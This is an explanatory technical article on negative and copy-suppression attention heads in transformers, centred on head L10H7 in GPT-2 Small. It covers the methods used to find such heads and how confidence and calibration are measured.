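# Suppression and negative attention heads in transformers: what removing them does to confidence, calibration and hedging

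## Attention heads, output probabilities and what confidence means

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Most heads that copy a token from the text raise its probability, but a few lower the probability of a token that the rest of the model is about to predict. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) defines these negative heads as heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular next tokens. "Suppression head" is a looser term for any head that makes some output less likely, and authors differ on which output they mean.

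McDougall and colleagues open with the phrase "All's fair in love and" as an example of what they call copy suppression. They study GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads that OpenAI released in 2019. Its earlier components predict " love" as the next word because it has just appeared. Near the end of the network, head 7 of layer 10 (written L10H7 or 10.7, counting from zero) lowers the score of " love", which makes " war" more likely.

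If the head is removed, the probability of " love" should go up, making the model worse on this phrase. On other sentences, the same head lowers the probability of the right answer, so removing it should help. Whether the model becomes overconfident without the head therefore has to be judged on average, over a lot of text. This requires defining "confidence" and separating the head's contribution from everything else the model computes.

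### From text to probabilities

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text. The vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a list of numbers the model has learned for that token. In each layer, the attention heads and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) read the vector and add their outputs to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The MLP is a block of neurons that works on each position separately.

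Because the residual stream is a sum, a component can erase an earlier component's output only by adding the negative of that output. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this to free up space in the stream, a kind of memory management. So a head that writes the opposite of what it reads is not necessarily suppressing a prediction.

Textbooks describe attention as stacking the outputs of a layer's heads and multiplying the stack by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the results. Removing one head therefore means dropping its term from the layer's sum.

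Each head does two separable jobs. The query-key part, or QK circuit, determines where the head attends: it compares the current position with every earlier one and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output-value part, or OV circuit, determines what the head writes, given where it attends. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$, the head adds

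$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is fixed after training. Multiplying it out with the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores gives an enormous table, which lists how attending to each token changes the score of every other token. The diagonal of that table holds each token's effect on itself. Positive entries there mean copying, and in a small one-layer model Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of 12 heads as significantly copying. A head with a mostly negative diagonal lowers whatever token it attends to.

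After the last layer, three steps lead from the stream to probabilities. A normalisation (LayerNorm in GPT-2) divides the vector by a measure of its overall size. The unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, then gives each token a score, its logit: the dot product of the token's row with the normalised vector. Finally softmax turns logits into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

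Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a negative head that only lowers the logit of " love" still raises the probability of " war" and every other token by the same factor. The normalisation also divides the logits of all tokens by the same number. A smaller divisor spreads the logits further apart and makes the whole distribution more confident, without any component having boosted a particular word.

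### Direct effect

The final stream is a sum of component outputs and the unembedding is linear, so each logit is also a sum of component contributions, apart from a constant. Normalisation complicates this split, so researchers hold its divisor at the value it took on the given input. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines a component's direct effect on a token as its contribution to that token's logit, which is the dot product of the component's output, after this adjustment, with the token's row of the unembedding matrix. This calculation is also called direct logit attribution.

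With invented numbers, the logits for the two candidate words might break down like this:

| Component | " love" | " war" |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads that copy from the text | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| MLP layers | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Negative head | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Logit | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The negative head has a direct effect of −2 on " love". The logit difference is the correct token's logit minus the logit of a chosen wrong token. Here it is 7.5 for " war" minus 5.5 for " love", or 2. If these were the only two tokens, softmax would give " war" a probability of 88%. Without the negative head's row, both logits would be 7.5 and each token would get 50%.

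That last step assumes that the other rows don't change, but in a real model they often do. Removing the head's output changes the input to later layers and the divisor in the normalisation. An ablation, which replaces a head's output and reruns the rest of the model, captures these changes along with the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda found that the direct effect and the effect measured by ablation rarely match.

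The arithmetic also works partway through the network. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after a middle layer, as though the model stopped there, to give a set of probabilities. McDougall and colleagues use it to establish what the model was about to predict at the point where head 10.7 acts. The reading is approximate. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) ran one passage through GPT-Neo-2.7B and got nothing interpretable from the logit lens before layer 21, while their own version, the tuned lens, produced sensible readings. A token that leads at layer 10 may also lose its place later, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, and information that the model relies on may never appear as a high-ranking token.

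*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) raises a sharper objection. Some components work mainly by affecting later ones, for instance by changing where a later head attends. For these components, projecting the output straight onto the vocabulary picks up a side effect, and the resulting interpretation is an illusion, however plausible the list of words looks. This is a modest concern for head 10.7, because only one full layer follows it and McDougall and colleagues found that most of its effect on the model's loss comes through its direct path to the logits. For a head in the first layer, which is followed by almost the whole network, the direct effect is weak evidence of the head's function.

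### A test sentence with two names

Much of the work on negative heads uses a single task, indirect object identification. In a typical example, the text first mentions that John and Mary went to the store and then breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "John", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored GPT-2 Small by the logit difference between the two names and by the probability of the correct one.

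Across 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56 and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, but the mean probability of the correct name was only 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 makes " John" about 35 times as probable as " Mary", so a softmax over just the two names would give " John" about 97%. Over the full vocabulary, close to half of the probability goes to words that are neither name. The same model output can therefore give a confidence of 97% or 49%, depending on which tokens count as possible answers.

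The logit difference also does not reflect some changes in confidence. If a head lowered the logits of both names equally, the difference would stay at 3.56 while the probability of " John" fell.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Three of these, which they called name mover heads, attend to " John" and copy it to the output. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to " John" but lower its probability. Here the negative heads make the correct answer less likely, the opposite of what happens with " love" and " war". Wang and colleagues speculated that the two heads might help the model "hedge", to avoid a high loss when it is wrong. By "hedge" they mean giving a flatter distribution over next tokens, not adding words like "perhaps" to the sentence.

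### Four meanings of confidence

The word "confidence" has the same trouble as "hedge". In this literature it can refer to four things.

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the top token, $\max_k p_k$. For multiple-choice questions, researchers usually take this maximum over the answer options only. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this, and counts a wrong answer as an overconfident error when its probability is at least 0.5.

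Entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, measures how spread out the whole distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and 2 bits when four tokens share it equally.

Verbalised confidence is the rating a model gives, often a percentage, when a prompt asks how sure it is. Hedging in words means using phrases such as "probably" or "I think" in the answer itself, whether or not the prompt asks about confidence.

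Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree widely, as an invented example shows. A model asked for the capital of Australia gives Sydney a probability of 0.55, Canberra 0.40, Melbourne 0.04 and Perth 0.01. The top probability is 0.55 and the entropy is 1.26 bits. If the remaining 0.45 were spread evenly over the other three cities, the top probability would stay the same but the entropy would rise to 1.71 bits. The same model may write "95%" when asked for its confidence as a percentage, and "It's probably Sydney, I think" when asked to answer in a full sentence. A reader who saw only one of these outputs could call the model torn based on the probabilities, nearly certain based on the percentage, or tentative based on the sentence.

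Different signals of confidence do diverge in real models. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several of them in 23 open model variants of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Probabilities over the answer letters tracked correctness best, followed by agreement among ten repeated samples and then hedging phrases. Stated percentages, which tended to be multiples of five, were worst. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made the internal signals less well calibrated and the verbalised ones better. The ranking was different when 8- to 12-billion-parameter models had to answer without options. Hedging phrases then did slightly better than the average probability of the answer's tokens.

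To score a hedge such as "probably", researchers must first convert it to a number. Terranova and colleagues asked ten annotators per language to each give a lower and an upper bound on the confidence that a phrase conveyed. The average range in English was 23 percentage points wide. Japanese annotators read the high-certainty phrases as less certain than annotators in the other languages did.

The gap between output probabilities and stated confidence is clearest in small instruction-tuned models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters which, when asked for a percentage, reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The entropy of their logits separated right answers from wrong ones much better. The same paper cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the residual stream carries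 a calibration signal and a verbalised-confidence signal in orthogonal directions. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) locates a compact circuit that inflates stated confidence on wrong answers. If the calibration and verbalised-confidence signals are this separate, removing a head that lowers a next-token logit could leave the stated percentage unchanged, and an experiment on one signal gives little guidance about the other.

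The token probability of an answer also depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question sets and kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed. They changed only the text in front of the answer when reading its probability. The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which signal, stated confidence or token probability, looked better calibrated. Comparisons of a model before and after removing a head therefore need identical prompts, and the size of any effect may hold only for that prompt.

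### Calibration and how to score it

A model is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the predictions it makes with confidence $p$ are correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.7 and which is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

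The usual score is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here is an invented set of 100 predictions in three bins:

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
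|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.8 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.14. This model is slightly underconfident in the bottom bin and overconfident in the other two, but ECE ignores the sign of these errors. Mean confidence minus accuracy keeps the sign and is 0.69 − 0.57 = 0.12.

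If removing a negative head adds 0.05 to every confidence and changes no answer, the gaps become 0, 0.15 and 0.25, and ECE rises to 0.17. If the model had been underconfident throughout, the same removal would have improved its ECE. So a negative head can help or hurt calibration, depending on whether the model is overconfident or underconfident to begin with, and this varies between models. Base language models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, but instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback make calibration worse even where accuracy improves. (In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in image classifiers and other networks, with miscalibration growing as classification error fell.) GPT-2 Small went through neither kind of training, which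 is one reason to be careful about applying results from it to a chat model. Published calibration figures for recent models are also scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none.

ECE has known weaknesses. It depends on the choice of bins. For GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports relative differences in ECE of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. ECE can also be perfect when the confidence scores are uninformative. A model that reported 0.57 for each of the 100 predictions above would have an ECE of zero.

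The Brier score avoids this second problem. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\hat p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Reporting a confidence of 0.57 every time gives a Brier score of 0.245. Reporting each bin's true accuracy (0.35, 0.50 or 0.70) gives 0.226. Both have an ECE of zero, but the second has a lower Brier score because it separates answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. Some studies, including *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), use a multi-class version that compares the whole vector of probabilities with a vector that has a 1 at the right answer and 0 elsewhere. Its values are not comparable with those of the two-outcome version.

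Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the correct answer. Pretraining minimises the NLL of next tokens. NLL penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss is 0.69 when the correct token has probability 0.5, and 4.61 when it has probability 0.01.

A simple calculation shows how the guess by Wang and colleagues could work under this penalty. Suppose a model has two candidates and its top candidate is right nine times in ten. If it gives that candidate a probability of 0.99, its average loss is 0.47. If a negative head reduces the probability to 0.90, the average loss falls to 0.33, even though the head has lowered the probability of the correct answer in nine cases out of ten. However, a higher loss after removing a head does not by itself show that calibration got worse, because NLL also rises when a model loses information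 about which token is right.

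## Finding the heads that lower the model's own prediction

Only a few of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads are negative heads. Researchers can look for them by measuring direct effects, by swapping a head's output for its output on another sentence, by reading its weights, or by training a switch for every head. These methods differ in how much computation they need, and each misses some heads that another finds.

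### Scanning direct effects

The search that needs the least compute runs the model on prompts with known answers, computes each head's direct effect on the correct token, and sorts the heads by their average effect. Negative heads end up at the bottom of the list. One forward pass (one run of the model) per prompt is enough to score every head. McDougall and colleagues scored heads this way but flipped the sign, so a high score means strong suppression.

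The result depends on which token the scan tracks. On the names task, a scan by logit difference counts a head as helpful if it lowers the wrong name's logit, even though the head is suppressing a token, as negative heads do. Wang and colleagues found such a head, 9.7, which attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit.

For ordinary web text, McDougall and colleagues used a version of the scan that needs no correct answer. They kept only the positions where the logit lens's top token had already appeared in the passage, and measured each head's direct effect on that token, right or wrong. This comes closer to the definition of a negative head, but it still does not detect heads that work by changing what later heads do.

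### Path patching

A direct effect doesn't show which part of the input a head is responding to. Wang and colleagues designed path patching to test this. For the names task it works as follows:

1. Run the model on a test sentence and on a copy with three unrelated random names, and store every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the test sentence again with one head's output swapped for its output on the random names. Hold all other heads at their stored outputs, but let the MLPs and normalisations recompute.
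3. Read the logits from the final residual stream and compare the logit difference with the original.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route through a later head but not the routes through later MLPs, so the result includes slightly more than the direct effect.

Swapping the output of any of the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) sharply reduced the logit difference. Swapping the output of 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it, so both heads normally push the prediction away from the correct name.

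Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs. With 200 pairs, testing all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small takes about 29,000 forward passes, which is little computation for such a small model. Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads and would need about 205,000 passes, each requiring far more computation. The results also depend on the replacement sentence. The version with random names should still end in a name, so a head that lowered all names equally would have nearly the same output in both runs and show almost no effect.

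### Reading the weights

A head can reduce the logit difference without lowering the logit of the token it attends to, for instance by raising the logit of the wrong name. The head's weights help distinguish these cases, because a head that lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to has a mostly negative diagonal in its output-value table. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that table has about 2.5 billion entries per head, so researchers usually summarise it.

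One summary uses eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the stretch factor, negative for a flip. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. A copying head scores close to 1 and an anti-copying head close to −1.

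Wang and colleagues used a more concrete test. They took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's output-value matrix and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five logits. Over 1,000 samples, it was there more than 95% of the time for each name mover and less than 20% of the time for the average head. When they reversed the sign of the matrix, the name was in the top five 98% of the time for the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, and 12% of the time for an average head. So when either negative head attends to a name, that name is nearly always among the five tokens the head lowers most.

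Reading a head's weights takes little compute and almost no text. However, it only shows what the head would write if it attended to a given token, which it may rarely do. In later layers, the residual stream at a token also contains much more than the token's identity. A negative pattern may come from a head that only clears space in the residual stream.

### Learning a gate for every head

The last method multiplies each head's output by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1, freezes the model's weights and trains only the gates. A layer's attention output becomes $\sum_h g_h h_i^{(h)}$, where $h_i^{(h)}$ is head $h$'s output at position $i$. Training minimises a chosen loss, usually with a penalty that drives a gate to 0 if its head contributes too little. Training all the gates together can reveal pairs of heads whose effect appears only when both are off, but it requires many forward and backward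 passes.

A closed gate doesn't show that a head is negative, because the head may be idle or another head may do the same job. Which gates close also depends on the training loss. Gates trained to increase the logit difference on the names task would tend to switch off 10.7, since it lowers the correct name's logit. Gates trained on ordinary next-token loss would tend to keep it, since McDougall and colleagues found that it lowers that loss on average. Training the gates for calibration could close a different set.

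### Anti-induction heads

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic came across such heads in early 2022 while studying induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends to "B" and raises its logit.

To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues gave each head two scores on sequences of random tokens. The prefix-matching score measures how much attention the head gives to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. The copying score measures how much the head raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had a high prefix-matching score but a negative copying score, meaning they attended where an induction head would but lowered those tokens' logits. Olsson and colleagues listed these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads among their unexplained curiosities, and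 McDougall and colleagues later named them anti-induction heads.

A negative copying score is weaker evidence of suppression than it sounds. The calculation subtracts the mean from the head's logit contributions, sets negative values to zero, takes the attended token's share of what remains, and rescales that share to run from −1 to 1. Because all the lowered logits become zero, a head scores −1 whether it greatly lowers the attended token's logit or leaves it unchanged. Olsson and colleagues showed that the score tracks the eigenvalue ratio, but only in small models without MLPs. They also left out a start-of-sequence token by mistake, which gave some heads anomalously low scores, and they ran no ablations on the large models where the anti-copying heads appeared. Their results show that these heads don't copy on random text, but determining whether they suppress anything required a direct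 measurement.

### Negative name movers

Wang and colleagues made such a measurement in GPT-2 Small later that year, and named 10.7 and 11.10 negative name movers. They also measured what happens when heads are missing. For this they used only the 26 heads of the names circuit, with all the others held at their average outputs, and removed heads from it in turn:

| Head removed | Already removed | Logit difference before | After |
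|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7, negative name mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| 11.10, negative name mover | 10.7 | 3.27 | 4.07 |
| 9.9, name mover | none | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| 8.10, S-inhibition head | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 1.01 | 0.24 |

Removing head 10.7 raises the logit difference by 0.94, which multiplies the odds of the correct name over the wrong one by about 2.6. Removing head 11.10 raises it by 0.80, a factor of about 2.2. Removing the name mover head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by only 0.36, although backup heads may make up for part of the loss. The two negative heads are therefore among the larger influences on this task. These figures are for the isolated circuit, and the effects in the full model may differ.

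The same two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also suppressed predictions in text without names. Wang and colleagues gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. During the repeat, both heads lowered the logit of the token that had followed the first time, as an anti-induction head would.

### Factual recall

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found the same two heads on a third task. They combined 15 prompts, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", with 15 countries and used path patching to see which heads affected the logit of the capital. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it whether the prompt contained zero, one or two worked examples, and still did so when the wording changed to "France's capital is".

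Lv and colleagues blocked both heads by replacing their outputs with averages over different countries, and followed the probabilities of " Paris" and " France" through the layers. The main change was that " France" kept more of its probability in layer 10, while " Paris" gained only slightly. The heads therefore seem to act mainly on " France", although they first appeared to suppress the correct answer, as on the names task. Since " France" is in the prompt and is the wrong answer, lowering it should help the model. This fits the account of 10.7 as a head that suppresses copied tokens.

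The probability of " Paris" still fell in the last layer, and blocking that layer's heads one at a time did not prevent this. Lv and colleagues then forced all the heads in the last layer to attend only to the current position. With no worked examples in the prompt, this raised the capital's probability after the layer's attention step from 13.41% to 31.68%. Most of these heads had been attending to the first token of the prompt. Some of them added common tokens such as "the" and "and" from that position, which diluted the answer. A scan for individual negative heads would miss most of this effect, because no single head is responsible for it.

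### Comparing heads across tasks and models

Separate reports had described heads that lower the model's prediction of a repeated random token, a name and a country. McDougall and colleagues suspected a common cause. An induction head writes a prediction of the repeated token into the residual stream, and a name mover head writes a prediction of the name. A head that lowers the prediction of any token the model is about to copy would lower both.

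McDougall and colleagues tested this on heads from GPT models, Pythia (open models from the research group EleutherAI) and SoLU models (small research models with a different activation function). They gave each head an anti-induction score, which measures how much it directly lowers the model's prediction of the repeated token in random sequences, and a suppression score, which measures the same effect on the correct name in the names task. Among heads with positive values on both, they report a strong correlation between the scores but give no coefficient. They found suppression heads in models as large as Pythia-6B.

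The correlation supports a common cause, but it covers only heads that suppress on both tasks. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the names task with web text, some heads suppressed in only one of the two settings, although none suppressed in one and promoted in the other. Both scores also measure only a head's output, so two heads could get similar scores even if different mechanisms determine where they attend. The mechanism in the larger models is still unexplained.

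McDougall and colleagues found suppression heads on web text in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models (most clearly heads 26.28 and 30.24, respectively), but the heads' direct effects were much smaller than in the other models. On the names task the effects were smaller still, and the heads no longer split into positive and negative groups. This may be because models with more heads spread the same behaviour over more of them. A search method that works well in GPT-2 Small, such as looking for outliers on the names task, may miss suppression heads in a larger model.

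### Heads that suppress attention

Some heads with similar names lower attention weights instead of logits. The best-known are the S-inhibition heads of the names circuit (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), where S stands for the subject, the repeated name " Mary" in the example sentence. Wang and colleagues found these heads by patching the path from each head to the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where the name movers attend. From the last position, the S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second " Mary", and their output makes the name movers attend less to the first " Mary" and more to " John".

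Wang and colleagues also worked out what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the position of the repeated name, its identity, or both had changed. The logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than identity. With both signals reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, and the model preferred " Mary" almost as strongly as it had preferred " John".

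Removing S-inhibition heads makes the model worse at the task, as the table shows for 8.10, while removing negative name movers increases its preference for the correct name. The S-inhibition heads are also useful in other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reproduced the names circuit in a larger GPT-2 model and compared it with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The two circuits shared about 78% of their most important heads. Making inactive parts of the coloured-objects circuit behave more as they do on the names task raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%.

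Recent work still blurs the distinction. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes S-inhibition heads as responsible for suppressing the wrong name, which summarizes the outcome fairly but omits the mechanism. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 with the claim that the heads "actively suppress its logit at the final position". This is wrong because the heads act through the name movers' attention.

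Head 1.5 of GPT-2 Small (L1H5) suppresses attention to copies of the current token. When the current token is " cat", the head attends to related words such as " dog" and " horse", but not to " cat" itself, even if the word occurs several times. If the text contains no related word, the head attends to the start-of-text token.

The cause lies in its query-key circuit. For a token with vector $x$, the attention score of the token with itself is

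$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i \cdot x)^2,$$

where $p_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the query-key matrix. Of its 64 eigenvalues, 33 are negative, and these lower a token's score with itself. Setting them to zero makes tokens attend to themselves more, and making them 10% larger has the opposite effect. Negative eigenvalues therefore indicate different things in a head's two circuits. In the query-key circuit they steer attention away from matching tokens, and only in the output-value circuit do they suggest that the head lowers the logits of tokens it attends to.

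### Missed heads and misread signs

Many searches look for the components that a model needs to do a task. McDougall and colleagues warn that methods which keep only the helpful components will ignore negative heads and give an unfaithful explanation of the model. The usual check, which compares the circuit's performance with the full model's, may not reveal the omission. Wang and colleagues built a smaller version of the names circuit without any negative or backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. The smaller circuit looked clearly worse only when they removed further heads from both the circuit and the model, and the model's performance fell much less. A search for negative heads should therefore rank heads by the size of their effect, whatever its sign.

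A negative effect on one task doesn't show that a head is harmful, or that it only suppresses. Head 8.10 helps to produce the right answer on the names task as an S-inhibition head, yet McDougall and colleagues also count it among GPT-2 Small's negative heads. On web text, they found that most heads in layers 9 to 11 directly increase the loss on more than a quarter of tokens. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 do so on most tokens, even though both reduce the loss on average. Almost any late head could therefore look harmful on a narrow enough task.

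## How one suppression head works: head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small

McDougall and colleagues propose that one algorithm, copy suppression, explains what L10H7 does on all of these tasks. When earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. They tested this by examining the head's weights and its behaviour on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

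### From " love" to " war"

To predict the word after "All's fair in love and", the model uses the residual stream at the last position, " and". Copy suppression then works as follows:

1. Components in earlier layers write a prediction of " love" into the stream at " and". The logit lens, applied just before the head acts, ranks " love" among the likeliest next tokens.
2. Head 10.7 forms its query from this stream and compares it with every earlier position. The position of " love" matches the prediction and gets a high attention weight.
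3. The head's output-value matrix turns what it reads there into a vector that points away from " love" in the unembedding. The logit of " love" falls, and " war" becomes more likely.

Suppression therefore depends on what earlier components predict. If none of them predicted " love", the head should attend little to the word's earlier occurrences, however many there are. A penalty on repeated words would make " love" less likely whether or not it had been predicted.

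Web text contains many similar cases. In one passage, Beijing is mentioned earlier and the text continues with "A university in". The model would otherwise predict " Beijing" again, but the head lowers that prediction, which makes the correct next token, " Northeastern", more likely.

McDougall and colleagues checked how common such cases are in a sample from the 5% of predictions where removing the head raised the loss most. That 5% accounts for half of the head's total benefit. They counted a prediction as copy suppression if it met three conditions: a token from the text was among the ten most likely predictions before the head acted, the head gave that token its highest or second-highest attention, and the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They found that 80% of the sampled predictions met all three. Because the sample covers only the cases where the head helps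 most, this result is weak evidence of how the head behaves on an average token.

The benefit is small in absolute terms. Removing the head's direct effect raised the average loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03. Removing its effects through later components raised the loss by 0.0016.

### What the head writes

If the account is right, the head's weights should lower the logit of almost any token it attends to. To check this, McDougall and colleagues computed the head's output-value table for the whole vocabulary. They represented each attended token by its effective embedding, the output of the first MLP for that token alone, because GPT-2 Small's later layers seem to rely on this vector more than on the original embedding. When they deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, the average loss on 3,000 documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044.

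With $u_i$ for token $i$'s row of the unembedding and $e_j$ for token $j$'s effective embedding, each entry of the table is

$$\text{OV}_{ij} = u_i^\top W_{OV}\, e_j.$$

Apart from normalisation, this is the change in token $i$'s logit when the head attends only to token $j$. The column for " love" therefore shows how attending only to " love" changes each token's logit.

For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column of 50,257, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. For 98.86%, it is in the bottom 5%. The least suppressed tokens are mostly function words such as " of", " that" and " the".

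The pattern also holds on real text, where the residual stream at an attended position contains more than the token's identity. McDougall and colleagues collected pairs of positions in OpenWebText where the head's attention weight was above 10%. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most.

In 42% of pairs, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most, but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended one that differed in capitalization, leading space, plural ending, word form or how it was split into tokens. For example, after "America's private prisons", the head attends to " prisons" and mainly lowers " prison", the word the model is about to predict.

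This happens partly because such variants have similar vectors. Their average cosine similarity in these cases was 0.52, where 1 means the same direction. McDougall and colleagues consider this too low to explain the whole effect and suggest the name "semantic copy suppression". The name is broader than the evidence supports, because their rules cover forms of the same word but not synonyms.

Research with sparse autoencoders also links head 10.7 to suppression. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct a layer's output as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports suppression features in the attention output of GPT-2 Small's layer 10, with head 10.7 as the largest contributor. The two studies share two authors, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

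### Where the head attends

To find out when the head attends to a token, McDougall and colleagues computed a second table from the query-key matrix:

$$\text{QK}_{ij} = u_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j.$$

Entry $(i, j)$ of this matrix is the attention score, before softmax, that an earlier token $j$ gets when the residual stream at the current position contains only a prediction of token $i$. In copy suppression, a prediction of " love" makes the head attend most strongly to " love", so the diagonal entry should be the largest in its row. It is for 95.72% of tokens.

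In the example, L10H7 looks for " love" at " and", which rules out a simpler explanation for its large diagonal. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a prediction of a token resembles the token itself. A head that looked for earlier copies of the current token could therefore have a large diagonal too, but at " and" it would look for another " and".

As a control, McDougall and colleagues replaced the predicted token's vector $u_i$ with the effective embedding $e_i$. The query then describes a position that holds token $i$, instead of one that predicts it. The table gives the median rank of the diagonal entry in its row, where 1 is the highest score, for head 10.7 and for head 3.0, which is known to attend to earlier copies of the current token:

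| Head | Query from the predicted token | Query from the current token |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | 1 | 78 |
| 3.0 | 1,910 | 2 |

The two heads show opposite patterns, so the control distinguishes between them. Head 10.7 responds much more strongly to predictions than to matching tokens. Rank 78 out of 50,257 is still in the top 0.2%, though, so the head retains some tendency to match like tokens.

The names task gives causal evidence for the same conclusion. Head 10.7 normally attends to " John" far more than to " Mary". McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' contribution to the head's input with their output on unrelated names. The gap in attention between the two names shrank to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. They also found that the attention score for " John" rose as they added more of name mover 9.9's output to the query. (This dependence also means that suppression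 weakens when the name movers are missing, which accounts for 39% of the model's self-repair in that setting.)

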